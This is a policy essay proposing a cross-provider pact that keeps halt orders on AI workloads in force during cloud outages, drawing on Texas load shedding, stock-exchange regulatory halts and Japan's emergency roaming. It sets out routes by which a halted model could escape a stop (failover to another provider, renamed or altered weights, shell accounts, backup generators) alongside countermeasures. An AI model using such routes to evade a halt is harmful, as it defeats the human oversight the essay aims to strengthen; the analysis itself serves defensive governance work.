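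In February 2021, operators in Texas recognised the emergency and ordered power cuts in time, but cutting the wrong circuits made the shortage worse. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, lost 15,000 MW of generation in five hours during a severe freeze. At 1:20 am on 15 February, it ordered a first cut of 1,000 MW.

ERCOT had shed 2,000 MW by the time the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, according to Community Impact (2021), and shedding a further 3,000 MW helped for only a few seconds before it dipped again. The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for four minutes and 23 seconds, S&P Global (2021) reports. After nine minutes below that level, more generators would have disconnected and might have brought down the whole Texas grid. Restarting it could have taken weeks or longer. Automatic shedding generally starts only at 59.3 Hz, so people had to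 make the cuts while the frequency was just above that level.

By 7 pm ERCOT had ordered cuts of 20,000 MW, more than a quarter of its record winter demand, and shedding continued for nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, according to NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the state's economy lost $80 billion to $130 billion. Storm damage to power lines caused some of the outages, so load shedding did not cause all of this harm.

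Texas utilities had lists of essential users to exempt from power cuts, but FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) found that most of the gas production and processing sites that investigators surveyed were not on them. Utilities therefore cut power to sites that supplied fuel to power stations. Suppose a circuit uses 50 MW, including 5 MW for a gas processing plant that fuels a 200 MW power station. Cutting the circuit saves 50 MW, but if the power station then runs out of gas, the grid is 150 MW worse off than before.

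Nobody knows how much gas Texas lost this way, because the cuts coincided with storm damage and freezing equipment. The cuts were probably not the main cause of the fuel shortage, since FERC reports that 60 percent of the generating units short of gas had already run into trouble by 14 February, before ERCOT cut anyone off. Even so, a better list would have cost almost nothing compared with the harm. Texas adopted a map of critical gas and electricity sites in April 2022, according to FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2022).

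The size of the cuts also made it hard to share them fairly. Utilities had to keep circuits carrying at least 25 percent of demand available for automatic shedding, in case the frequency fell again. With up to 28 percent of demand already cut, and hospitals and other listed users exempt, they had few circuits left to rotate. They used some of the circuits reserved for automatic shedding for manual cuts, which weakened the last defence against a complete blackout.

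A cloud provider's list of essential users could contain the same kind of gap. A hospital's records system might depend on a login service from a small software company that nobody thought to list. If B stopped that company's workload to free chips or servers, the hospital's own machines would keep running but its doctors couldn't log in. A provider can test its list more easily than a utility can. It could run a copy of the hospital's service, block everything not on the list, and see what stops working.

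### What Texas requires of data centres

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, governs how large electricity users connect to the grid and reduce demand in an emergency. It sets a 75 MW threshold for most of its rules on large users, which the state's Public Utility Commission can lower for new connections. Before a new customer connects directly to the high-voltage network, regardless of the customer's size, its utility must have a plan to cut it off during load shedding and must install any equipment the plan requires.

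| Situation | Which customers | Who orders the cut | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT is shedding load | Those that connected at high voltage after 2025, except critical industrial users and gas facilities | The utility, as part of ERCOT's cuts | The utility consults the customer as far as is feasible |
| ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy | New or expanded sites above 75 MW whose backup generators can cover at least half their demand | ERCOT, through the utility | The customer chooses between running its generators and reducing its use |
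| ERCOT expects an emergency | Sites of at least 75 MW that have sold it this service | ERCOT | At least 24 hours' notice, for payment |
| Emergency at a site where a new data centre shares an existing power plant's connection | Data centres of at least 75 MW | ERCOT | Full cut within 30 minutes, without payment |

The commission applied the 30-minute rule in July 2026 to a planned 260 MW AI data centre beside a Texas wind farm, which the computing company Crusoe was developing with Google. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes the dispute. A neighbouring Crusoe data centre of similar size was already required to disconnect, so together the two would have to give up about twice the wind farm's maximum output, which the companies called double-counting. The commission replied that if only one data centre stopped, the other would use all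 the wind farm's power and none would reach the grid. Similarly, an order to halt an AI workload can fail if it reaches only one of two providers, because the other can take over the work.

Crusoe also argued that shutting down in 30 minutes could break servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk that the company had accepted in return for a faster connection. Its one concession was to require ERCOT to give an hour's warning "when practicable". The data loss, at least, should usually be manageable. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example has a training state of 16 TB, which would take about 13 minutes to save at 20 GB per second.

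The conditions also bind any later owner of the site, so selling the data centre would not remove them. A pact would need a similar rule for halted customers that return through a shell company. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, suggests that the order could become an early template for other large users that share a power plant's connection.

Texas is still working out other parts of the system. In July the commission approved rules on "ride-through", which means staying connected during a brief disturbance instead of switching to backup power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). If many data centres disconnected at once, the grid would suddenly have too much power. On 18 September the commission adopted connection standards that were softer than its March proposal, dropping a non-refundable fee and extending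 some deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

Governor Greg Abbott paused new data-centre connections in August while the state audited the projects waiting to join the grid. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). The audit covers matters such as funding, ownership, and water and power use, but does not change who may order a cut.

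### Data centres that use less power on request

Some companies want data centres to reduce their power use before a grid operator has to cut anyone off. Enlit reports that Emerald AI, a startup that makes software for this, and the chip maker Nvidia tested the idea at five commercial data centres over about a year. In March 2026, Nvidia announced that the two were working with several large power companies on flexible data centres that could connect to the grid sooner (NVIDIA, 2026). They planned to open the first commercial one, a 96 MW Nvidia site in Virginia, later that year (Fortune, 2026). Google has also signed contracts to reduce its data centres' demand when the grid needs it.

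A data centre can cut its power use by slowing jobs down, pausing them, or moving them to another site. Moving them may not help if both sites are on the same grid. A company that shifts 50 MW of work from Dallas to Houston still draws about 50 MW from the ERCOT grid. Moving jobs helps if the second site is on a different grid with power to spare, or if the problem is an overloaded line near the first site.

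If flexible data centres become common, software will routinely move and pause jobs, and halted workloads will have more chances to restart by accident. Suppose a provider pauses 200 jobs at 5 pm to save power, and at 6 pm a court orders it to stop one of them. At 8 pm the grid recovers, and the scheduling software resumes all 200. To prevent this, the provider has to record the power shortage and the court order as separate reasons for keeping a job off. The software should restart a job only when no reason remains.

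Electrical workers follow a similar rule. Before repairing a machine, each worker puts a personal padlock on its switch, and nobody can turn the machine on until every worker has removed their own lock. Under a pact, A could lift its power restriction without affecting the court's lock, and B would have to respect both.

### Who may reconnect

A household can't reconnect itself after load shedding because the utility controls the switch. The utility waits for the grid operator's instruction, and the operator waits until there is enough supply. In February 2021, the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid north of Texas, twice cut customers off after losing imported power. FERC reports that it restored them once the imports returned. Texas law similarly requires large customers that sell ERCOT emergency cuts in their demand to stay off until the alert ends or they can safely return.

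Utilities also restore power in stages. After a long outage in cold weather, nearly every heater on a circuit starts at once, so the circuit can draw more power than it did before the cut. Reconnecting everyone together could make the grid frequency fall again and force another cut. After Google restored Railway's account, Railway held back its users' queued updates for much the same reason.

Power lines, unlike households, often reconnect automatically. Many faults are brief, as when lightning strikes or a branch touches a line, so a switch opens and then closes again by itself. If the fault keeps returning, the switch locks open until someone decides to close it. On the afternoon of the blackout, one of the three Ohio lines shut down and reconnected repeatedly, burning back the tree that touched it, before its switch locked open at 3:41 pm.

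Failover software could work this way too, restarting a workload automatically after a first failure, and perhaps a second, but then waiting for a person. This would help when a workload kept failing because of a fault that travelled with it. After a halt, the software should lock the workload out immediately, because even one automatic restart can undo a court's order.

### Obeying first and disputing later

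During load shedding, a utility follows the operator's order at once and can object afterwards. Crusoe and its partners argued over their terms before the new data centre opened. Once it is running, they will have 30 minutes to comply with an order from ERCOT, which is too short to challenge it in court first. Anthropic took much the same approach with Fable 5, complying once the formal order arrived.

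The rule of obeying first and contesting later makes sense for grids because a mistaken cut usually leaves some customers without power for a few hours, while a delay can leave everyone without it for days. The argument is equally strong for an AI workload that could do serious harm within hours. It is weaker for a halt with no end date, since a company could lose most of its customers while it waited for a hearing. A pact that required members to obey first would therefore need a quick review and expiry dates for orders.

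An order to shed load is also harder to misuse than an order to halt an AI workload. ERCOT normally tells utilities how many megawatts to cut, and the utilities choose the circuits from existing plans, whereas a halt order singles out a customer or model. Utilities know whose orders to follow, but a global cloud provider may receive conflicting orders from courts and governments in several countries. Members of a pact could agree to obey halt orders immediately only if they had already settled which authorities could issue them and on what grounds.

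### Why cutting the power doesn't halt the work

Unlike a household that loses power, which can't switch to another grid, a halted AI workload can move to another provider. If provider A halts a workload and blocks it from restarting, that block has no effect at provider B unless B agrees to honour it.

Load shedding also differs from an AI shutdown in its purpose. A grid operator only wants to reduce demand on its network, so customers can keep using other sources of power. Under Texas's law, a data centre with large backup generators can satisfy ERCOT's order by starting them, and every workload inside can continue. If the state were trying to stop a rogue AI in that building, switching to generators would defeat the order.

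The switches that Texas requires give utilities a tested way to disconnect a large data centre, but ERCOT can order their use only to protect the grid. This limits their usefulness for halting AI. Authorities that wanted to shut a site down for another reason would need separate legal powers and would also have to stop its generators.

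## Stock exchanges and mobile networks: sharing capacity while keeping a stop in force

American stock exchanges compete to trade the same shares, but if one of them halts trading in a share for certain reasons, all the others must stop trading it too. Japanese mobile carriers let each other's customers use their networks after a disaster, but a customer whom the home carrier has suspended can't escape the suspension by using a rival's network. Both industries can therefore make a stop on one share or one subscriber apply at competitors too, which power grids never needed to do.

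### How one exchange stops a share everywhere

A company usually lists its shares on one exchange, such as Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), but investors can trade them on many others. NYSE explained in a 2025 filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the listing exchange keeps some duties of its own. It checks that the company still meets the exchange's standards, monitors trading in the share, and halts trading when investors need protection.

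The UTP Plan (2021) contains the rules for Nasdaq-listed shares, which the exchanges proposed and the SEC approved. It defines two kinds of halt:

- In a regulatory halt, the listing exchange stops trading in a share on every exchange, for instance because the company is about to publish important news.
- In an operational halt, an exchange stops trading only on its own system, for instance because its computers have failed. The other exchanges can carry on.

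A second plan, for shares listed elsewhere, uses the same definitions, according to the SEC's notice in the Federal Register.

To declare a regulatory halt, the listing exchange notifies the other exchanges and the "processor", a central service that combines prices and trades from all of them. The processor sends the notice on the same two data feeds that carry those prices and trades, which every exchange must monitor throughout market hours. If the processor can't send the notice, the listing exchange must announce the type of halt and its start time through other channels, such as its own data feeds or a public website. The halt begins when the listing exchange declares it, even if a communications fault delays the notice.

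Sending halts over the price feed is a good choice because an exchange needs that feed for its ordinary business and would quickly notice if it failed. If a compute-sharing pact used a separate channel only for halts, it might break without anyone noticing for months. A pact could instead send halts over the connection through which B learns which workloads need help.

If the processor itself fails and a backup doesn't take over in time, the exchanges' rules also let the listing exchange declare a regulatory halt until reliable prices return. Such a halt makes the market "fail closed", in the terms used for OpenAI's Control Room.

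The SEC's approval makes the plan binding on every exchange that trades these shares, whereas a compute-sharing pact would bind only its members.

### An outage at NYSE and a wrong command at Arca

On 8 July 2015, the NYSE and a smaller sister exchange, now called NYSE American, stopped trading for about three and a half hours because of a technical failure. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2018) reports that connections between customers and the trading computers began to fail at about 10:45 am, and that by 11:14 the problem had reached 22 of the 25 main trading units. The exchanges' president ordered a full suspension at about 11:27, and it took effect five minutes later.

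NYSE-listed shares kept trading on other exchanges, because nothing was wrong with the shares themselves. American rules normally forbid an exchange to trade at a worse price than another exchange displays, but an exchange can declare "self-help" and ignore the quotes of one that is malfunctioning. Some rivals had already declared self-help against NYSE, starting at 10:51, about 41 minutes before it shut down.

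During those minutes NYSE continued to label its quotes as normal, although many customers couldn't reach them. The SEC found this negligent. A receiving provider should similarly expect a failing provider to send wrong information for a while. B can detect an outage at A, as NYSE's rivals did, but it needs a label to recognise a halt.

Three months earlier, at about 10:05 am on 31 March, a software fault at another sister exchange, NYSE Arca, produced 212 million unwanted messages. After trying for about 20 minutes to clear them, Arca decided to suspend trading on its own system in 134 securities that it listed. Its staff looked up the wrong procedure in their manual and ran commands that labelled the suspension a regulatory halt, so trading in all 134 stopped on every exchange.

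Arca had also sent the market a written message that correctly described the problem as Arca being unavailable. Anyone who read it would have concluded that other exchanges could carry on, but the coded halt required them to stop. Arca corrected the mistake at 10:46, about 20 minutes after making it, which freed the other exchanges to trade the securities. Arca itself didn't resume until about 12:19, so investors could trade elsewhere for the last hour and a half of its outage.

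The Arca halt was a mistake, but it shows how far a regulatory label reaches, since a genuine halt would have spread the same way. Arca later rewrote its procedures to separate the two kinds of halt more clearly. An engineer in a hurry at a compute provider could make the same error in either direction. If provider A labels an outage as a halt, provider B turns away customers who need help, and if A labels a halt as an outage, B restarts something that should stay off. The second error is usually worse, so a provider's software could let staff record an outage quickly but require a second person to confirm any change from "halt" to "outage".

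The two categories can overlap. Under the rules in force in 2015, Arca could not respond to a technical fault like this one by stopping trading everywhere. The 2021 plan lets a listing exchange do so if a malfunction is severely disrupting the whole market, for example by flooding it with false orders. A compute-sharing pact might need a similar exception in case A's damaged systems started sending B duplicate or corrupted workloads.

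After the Arca incident, competing exchanges worked on an arrangement to back one another up if a listing exchange can't hold its closing auction, which sets a share's official price for the day. The arrangement is limited to that one essential function.

The SEC has been less willing to let one exchange depend entirely on another. For about a year from November 2015, NYSE's plan for a wide-scale disruption was to rely on Arca's backup system in Chicago. The SEC found that NYSE had therefore failed to maintain adequate backup of its own, even though the same company owned both exchanges. Regulators of banks or hospitals might likewise refuse to accept a pact in place of a cloud provider's own spare sites.

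### Who may lift a halt

Only the listing exchange can end a regulatory halt. Another exchange may resume trading once the listing exchange has notified it that the halt is over. An exchange's rule filing in the Federal Register (2025) describes this as a duty to wait until the listing exchange has "cleared the security". A rival that thinks the halt is excessive can complain but can't resume trading on its own judgement.

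There is one partial exception, for halts caused by a failure of the processor. The listing exchange announces a time when trading may resume, and if it then doesn't reopen the share on its own system within a set period, the other exchanges may start trading without it. The listing exchange still decides when the halt ends, but a technical problem of its own can't stop the share from trading elsewhere.

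An AI halt needs the same separation. If a court lifts its order against an agent while A's site is still flooded, B should be able to start the agent immediately, without waiting for A to recover, because the court's decision ended the halt.

### Emergency roaming in the United States

A mobile phone normally uses its own carrier's masts. When it roams, it uses another carrier's masts and the home carrier pays. Roaming is common abroad, but carriers in the same country often don't allow it because they compete partly on coverage.

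After Superstorm Sandy caused long outages in 2012, American carriers and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, agreed on a voluntary scheme for carriers to help each other. The FCC made it compulsory in 2022 as the Mandatory Disaster Response Initiative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* (2025). It applies to every mobile carrier that runs its own network.

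According to an FCC notice, each carrier has needed signed roaming agreements and mutual aid arrangements since 1 May 2024. A separate FCC order requires carriers to test roaming and to report on how well they carried out the scheme after a disaster. The FCC presumes the agreements are confidential when carriers file them, so rivals don't have to publish their terms. European governments have been much slower to sign their gas agreements.

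Any one of three events activates the American scheme: the federal government activates its emergency support team for communications, the FCC activates its disaster reporting system, or an FCC official responds to a request from a state that has begun its own emergency response. (The Congressional Research Service says the first two must both occur, but the FCC's notice lists them as alternatives.) In each case a public body, rather than the carrier that wants help, decides that there is an emergency.

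The duty to provide roaming is weaker than it sounds. It applies only if the requesting carrier has lost the use of its network and taken every step to restore it, and the other carrier has found that roaming is technically feasible and won't harm service to its own subscribers. Since the helper judges feasibility and harm itself, the duty is close to a promise to help "where capacity allows", although having to report afterwards should discourage a carrier from refusing without a good reason.

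### When the home carrier can still confirm the customer

Japan's carriers launched their own scheme, JAPAN Roaming, on 1 April 2026, as they had announced in NTT DOCOMO's *Japan's Mobile Carriers Launch “JAPAN Roaming,” a Nationwide Emergency Roaming Service* (2026). Its full roaming mode provides calls, text messages and slow data, while its other mode allows only calls to the police, the fire and ambulance services, and the coast guard.

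Which mode is possible depends mainly on the home carrier's core network, the central computers that hold its subscriber database. A SIM card contains a subscriber number, called an IMSI, and a secret key that is also stored in that database. When a phone tries to use a rival's mast, the rival asks the home carrier for a test that only a SIM with the right key can pass, so the home carrier can vouch for the customer or decline to.

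| State of the home carrier's core network | What the rival can check | Service | What the emergency services receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | The customer's identity and the state of the contract | Calls, texts and data | The phone number |
| Partly working, but can still confirm identity | The customer's identity | Emergency calls only | The phone number |
| Unable to confirm identity | Nothing reliable | Emergency calls only, and nobody can call back | The IMSI |

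In most disasters, the core network survives. Loss of power or of the lines to the masts caused 96.5 percent of mast failures in the 2024 Noto earthquake, according to *非常時における携帯電話サービスの事業者間ローミング等に関する電気通信設備に係る技術的条件* (2026), a draft report by the Japanese government advisory council 情報通信審議会. Full roaming is designed for this situation, which is like a fire at one of A's sites while its control plane keeps running elsewhere.

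Under ソフトバンク's *「JAPAN ローミング™」提供条件書* (2026), the carrier SoftBank's customer terms, nobody can use full roaming on a line that SoftBank has suspended or restricted, even during a disaster. The reasons for a suspension or restriction include unpaid bills, a lost or stolen phone, and a spending limit that the customer has reached.

Milder restrictions carry over as well. Full roaming limits data speed to 300 kilobits per second, but a customer SoftBank has already slowed to 128 for using up their monthly data stays at 128 on the rival's network. Similarly, if A had allowed a model to run only behind a filter, B should require the filter too.

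The speed limit also lets the helper serve more people. The council reports that carriers tested the limit against past disasters and expected to cope without harming their own customers, provided that the displaced users spread across several rivals. A compute provider could ration similarly. In the earlier example, B had enough idle chips for a fifth of A's displaced work. B could answer requests more slowly and accept all the customers who only needed to run finished models, instead of accepting a fifth of A's customers. Each model would still need enough memory to load, so rationing would stretch B's capacity less than it stretches a mobile network's.

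Japan's carriers have used the scheme at least twice. An earthquake of the highest intensity on the Japanese scale hit Kumamoto on the evening of 28 July 2026, and roaming for Docomo and KDDI customers began that evening, according to ケータイ Watch's *熊本県の地震を受け「JAPANローミング」開始、ドコモ・KDDIユーザー向け* (2026). btw.media reports that KDDI offered full roaming because its masts had lost power and connections. KDDI's notice included no figures on how many people used the service or how often it worked. In October, a typhoon knocked out part of Docomo's network on remote islands in Okinawa, and the company again offered roaming (ケータイ Watch, *ドコモ、台風30号で沖縄・与那国町と竹富町の一部に通信障害 JAPANローミング提供*, 2026).

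The carriers told the council that setting up the service takes hours. The affected carrier first tries to repair its network, then decides whether it needs help and sends its rivals a standard request form. Each rival checks its own network, changes its settings and admits the extra phones gradually, because thousands connecting at once could overload it. To save time, the carriers now begin talks immediately after any earthquake of the highest intensity, and contact each other when a large storm is approaching.

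The carriers have also struggled to practise. They ruled out a live drill because it would move the phones of people who hadn't agreed to take part to another network, so they rely on staff exercises and tests of individual phones. A compute-sharing pact would be easier to test, since customers could volunteer a workload.

### When nobody can confirm the customer

If the home carrier's core network fails, the rival can't tell a paying subscriber from someone with a stolen phone, so it allows only emergency calls.

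The council withholds full roaming mainly for technical reasons. A failing core network may send out floods of control messages, and one failed identity check can set off others. If rival carriers connected to it and admitted all its users, the trouble could spread to their own customers. The council makes an exception for emergency calls because lives depend on them, and about 60 percent of Japan's emergency calls come from mobile phones.

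Even this small service carries a privacy risk. Without the home carrier's database, the emergency services receive the caller's IMSI instead of a phone number, and can later ask the home carrier who it belongs to. If the phone has a false IMSI, the carrier may hand over an innocent customer's details. The council considered this lawful because Japanese privacy law has exceptions for protecting life and helping public authorities, but it asked carriers to warn people. NTTドコモ's *不正IMSIにより発信者本人以外のIMSI／IMSIに紐づく利用者情報が緊急通報受理機関へ提供されることに伴う改定* (2026) sets out the resulting change to Docomo's privacy policy.

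Emergency calls are a good choice of minimum service because the carrier controls where they go. A caller with a stolen phone can reach an ambulance but can't use the network for anything else. B could likewise offer a customer it knows nothing about only services whose content B controls. For example, B could let the customer's staff use a model B already runs for the public, with B's own filters, but refuse to run any weights or code the customer brings. Limiting an unknown customer to a few chips would be much less safe, since a dangerous model can fit on two servers.

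This minimum would help a hospital much less than an emergency call helps an injured person. The hospital mostly needs its own records system, and B couldn't open patient records to someone whose identity it hadn't confirmed, so hospitals and other essential users would need to pass B's know-your-customer check before any emergency.

### Why a model is harder to identify than a share or a SIM

A halted share can't return under another name, because each listed share has a unique symbol that its owner can't change. More importantly, the owner would gain nothing from a copy, because buyers want that company's share, not a counterfeit. A copy of a model, however, is as useful as the original, whatever its name.

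A SIM card is hard to copy because the secret key stays inside the chip. But a suspended subscriber can often get a new SIM from another carrier, so the stop applies to the line rather than the person. That is adequate for an unpaid bill, but it would be a poor way to stop someone from running a dangerous agent, since they could open another account.

The developer of a closed model such as Fable 5 plays a role similar to the listing exchange, because every cloud gets the model from it under a known name. Nobody has that role for open or stolen weights, so a notice that names the model won't catch a copy that has been renamed or slightly altered, or one that runs under a shell company's account.

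Mobile networks offer a partial remedy. An exchange publishes what nobody may trade, but a mobile carrier confirms who may connect, so changing a SIM's number only makes the check fail. A could similarly issue a signed pass for each workload it is running, containing a fingerprint of the workload's files, and store the passes where B can reach them. If each pass lasted ten minutes and A stopped renewing it after a halt, a workload that A halted at noon would have no valid pass when A's cooling failed at 3 pm. The customer couldn't get around the halt by altering or renaming the files, because the altered version wouldn't match any pass.

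The passes would still leave a short gap. If A renewed a workload's pass at 2:50 and halted the workload at 2:55, the pass would still be valid at 3:00, so B would need the halt notices as well. The passes would also require customers to keep identical files at both providers, and a training run would need a new fingerprint for every checkpoint.

Unlike a list of approved models, this system wouldn't require anyone to judge whether each adapted model was safe. A would only certify that it had been running the workload and had not halted it. If a customer was already running an altered copy of a banned model on A undetected, the customer would get a valid pass and B would run the copy too. The pact would keep that model running through an outage, but it wouldn't restart one that A had stopped. Passes also wouldn't prevent someone from taking the altered copy to B as an ordinary new customer,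 which they could do without any pact.

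## Clauses, priority rules and checks for a pact that respects a halt

Signed passes and halt notices are useful only if providers have agreed on who issues them, who must respect them, and who gets machines when there aren't enough. The pact described here is a proposal that no provider has adopted. Most of its terms copy existing practices in other industries, and the rest are meant to prevent failures seen in the earlier cases.

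*Cloud Reassurance* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment study in which Amazon, Google and Microsoft took part, says that cloud providers might have to work together in an emergency but face commercial, political and operational barriers to doing so. It also says that no single American agency has clear authority to set requirements for the cloud. Members of the pact would therefore have to appoint their own independent coordinator, which under this proposal certifies outages and runs the halt register.

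### The clauses and the cases behind them

| Clause | What members agree | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Help starts only when the coordinator certifies a loss of capacity, and a suspension never counts as one | Energy emergency alerts, which a reliability coordinator declares |
| Exclusion | A workload under a halt order has no claim on B's machines | JAPAN Roaming, which keeps suspended lines off rivals' networks |
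| Halts that follow | If someone halts a workload after it has moved, B stops it, and only the issuer can lift the halt | Regulatory halts on stock exchanges |
| Refusal | B may refuse or stop any displaced workload, but has to give the coordinator a reason | Parler, which several hosts turned down |
| Standby copies | Copies stored at B under the pact stay locked until B has checked the workload | OpenAI's Control Room, which refuses requests it can't confirm |
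| Logs and drills | A and B record every transfer and test the pact twice a year | The untested mutual aid letters that GAO found |
| End dates | Help ends after 14 days, and register entries after 30, unless someone renews them | The Fable 5 order, which had no end date |
| Protection | No member can claim damages from another for obeying a valid entry | The task force's advice after the 2003 blackout |
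| Appeal | A confirms or withdraws an unreviewed suspension within an hour, and a panel rules on disputed entries within a day | Google's mistaken suspension of Railway |

The time limits are starting points for negotiation.

The exclusion removes a halted customer's claim on the emergency reserve at every member, but each member may still sell that customer ordinary service unless an order binds that member too. Because the exclusion is much narrower than a ban, it limits the damage from a mistaken or politically motivated order.

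The coordinator enters only three kinds of halt in the register: those ordered by courts or authorities that the members have named in advance, those that follow a developer's withdrawal of its own model, and those based on a danger that A has documented and a person has reviewed. If A cuts off a customer over an unpaid bill, it stops renewing the passes for that customer's workloads. B then has no obligation to the customer but may choose to accept them, and nobody has to circulate a list of late payers.

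B's right to refuse could reduce the pact to a promise to help "where capacity allows". B may therefore refuse for lack of capacity only after it has used up its agreed share of the reserve. It can refuse for legal or safety reasons at any time, and the coordinator publishes how often each member does so.

The clause on standby copies takes the most machinery. A can't delete a customer's copies at B when it halts a workload, but the pact can lock them with a method that cryptographers have known since 1979, which splits a key into shares:

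1. The customer encrypts the model's files and stores them at B. A, B and the coordinator each receive one share of the key. Any two shares rebuild the key, and one share alone is useless.
2. If A fails, the coordinator checks the workload and sends B its share. B combines it with its own and starts the job without needing anything from A.
3. If somebody halts the workload, A and the coordinator withhold their shares, and B can't open the files.

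The lock can't stop a model that B has already opened, so if a halt arrives later, B also has to end the job and delete the key. The lock also doesn't affect a private backup that the customer keeps elsewhere under its own key. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a further protection, tying each program to one system identity so that nobody can clone it, which would keep one failover from turning into several running copies. Full on-chip controls of this kind are not yet available for most hardware.

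Chips can't supply the logs either. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even Nvidia's H100 has no built-in log that would reveal tampering. A's and B's control planes therefore have to produce the logs. Each sends the coordinator a copy as events happen, so that neither can rewrite its version afterwards.

Pendleton and colleagues recommend exercises with outside participants that also serve as stress tests. Each drill under the pact should include a workload that ought to stay off, because otherwise B could pass every drill by starting everything on the list. For example, the coordinator could halt a harmless test job at A, cut A off from the network, and check whether B starts the job.

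### Who gets machines first

Cloud contracts already leave providers a lot of room to rank their customers. Morgan Lewis' *Contracting for Cloud Computing Capacity*, a law firm's guide, warns that many contracts promise only "commercially reasonable efforts" to supply capacity and let the provider decide which workloads come first. The pact would replace these private choices with three classes that apply at every member:

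- Essential services, such as hospital records and emergency dispatch, along with whatever they depend on.
- Ordinary customers, whose users notice within minutes when the service stops.
- Deferrable work, mainly large training runs and other long jobs that can resume from a checkpoint.

These classes apply to workloads rather than customers. A hospital's patient records system is essential, but a training run by its research department is deferrable. Halted work belongs to no class, so a hospital can't get compute for a halted model by citing its patients' needs.

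Displaced work may push aside only work of a lower class. B pauses deferrable jobs to make room for A's ordinary customers, but it disconnects its own ordinary customers only for A's essential services, and only as a last resort. The EU's gas rule similarly reserves compulsory cuts for when they are needed to supply a neighbour's protected customers. A must pause its own deferrable work before it asks B for help.

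Suppose A serves 100 units of work, of which 10 are essential, 30 ordinary and 60 deferrable. A day after A halts a training run that had been using another 15 units, a site fails and A is left with 30 units of capacity.

| Stage | A's capacity | Running at A | Running at B | Paused | Halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 100 | 10 essential, 30 ordinary, 60 deferrable | Nothing | Nothing | 15 |
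| After the failure | 30 | 10 essential, 20 ordinary | 10 ordinary | 60 deferrable | 15 |
| Partly repaired | 50 | 10 essential, 30 ordinary, 10 deferrable | Nothing | 50 deferrable | 15 |
| Fully repaired | 100 | 10 essential, 30 ordinary, 60 deferrable | Nothing | Nothing | 15 |

A's essential and ordinary customers need 40 units. It has 30, so it asks B for 10. If A could claim for everything that had stopped running, it would ask for 70 units, or 85 if its list still included the halted run.

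If B is the same size, has the same mix of work and has no idle chips, it pauses 10 of its own 60 deferrable units. Together, the two providers have then paused 70 units of training and other long jobs, and no ordinary customer of either has lost service.

A worse failure could leave A with 5 units. It would then need 35 from B, with 5 for essential services and 30 for ordinary customers. If B could free only 20, the first 5 would go to essential services and the other 15 to ordinary customers, whose remaining 15 units of demand would have to wait.

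When A recovers, it first takes back the work at B and then resumes its paused jobs. It checks the register again before each restart, because a court may have halted one of those jobs in the meantime. The training run that A halted before the failure isn't in the queue, so it stays off even when A has spare machines.

A pays B its ordinary rent and compensates the customers whose jobs B paused. B earns no emergency premium, so it gains nothing by holding chips back. The coordinator would also have to audit the classes, because A has an incentive to label everything ordinary and customers have one to call themselves essential.

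### What B checks before starting a workload

B makes five checks:

1. Has the coordinator certified the outage, and at what time did A fail?
2. Did the workload have a valid pass at that time, and do the files match it?
3. Does the halt register contain an entry that covers the workload?
4. Who is the customer, and who owns it?
5. Do B's own legal duties, or conditions such as a filter that A had imposed, limit what B can run?

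The checks on passes and register entries rely on digital signatures. A court or provider signs an entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it. Each entry records its scope, issuer and grounds, whether a person reviewed it, which files the customer may still collect, and when it ends.

A signature would stop a stranger from posting a false order, but it doesn't guarantee that an order is wise or lawful, or prevent a mistake like NYSE Arca's. Two people therefore have to sign any relabeling of a "halt" as an "outage".

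### Passing on the customer's identity

A sends B the customer's legal name, its ultimate owner, and the date and depth of A's last know-your-customer check. The owner has been particularly important since 19 November 2026 because of American export rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that supplying advanced chips to a data centre now requires a licence if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Companies with an ultimate parent there count too, so B can't rely on a customer's local address.

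The rule's threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100 chips. It applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A pact could conceivably create such a link. If A provided 500 H100s to Chinese-owned customers and B provided 400, each would be below the threshold, but they would exceed it if the government counted them together. It isn't clear whether a standby agreement that is idle most of the year would count as a link. Providers could ask the government in a comment, which it is accepting until 19 January 2027.

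### Recognising a model from its weights

Exact file fingerprints are good enough for passes, which only have to match files the customer registered beforehand, but they won't match a banned model after even a small change to the model.

Researchers are working on fingerprints that survive such changes. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tests whether two models have a common ancestor. A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the data passing through. Thakur and Khoury multiply the weights going into each block by those coming out, then subtract a pattern that all trained models share. The remainder is particular to a model and its relatives. They match up the two models' blocks and average how similar their remainders are. The resulting score is near 1 for related models and near 0 for unrelated ones.

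In tests on small language models with about 30 million parameters, the score perfectly separated altered copies from independently trained models. The alterations included further training, removing some weights and storing the weights less precisely. The method also correctly sorted ten public models of the LLaMA-2 type into three related models and seven unrelated ones. The small test models are more than 30,000 times smaller than the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, so these results are weak evidence about frontier models.

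The method compares only models with the same number and width of layers. It also misses distilled models, which are trained from fresh weights to imitate another model's answers.

Using it in a halt register would raise a further problem, because the score doesn't distinguish a parent model from its child or sibling. If one dangerous version of a popular open-weight model were halted, every harmless version would match it too. A match would justify questions from a person, but not automatically refusing a customer.

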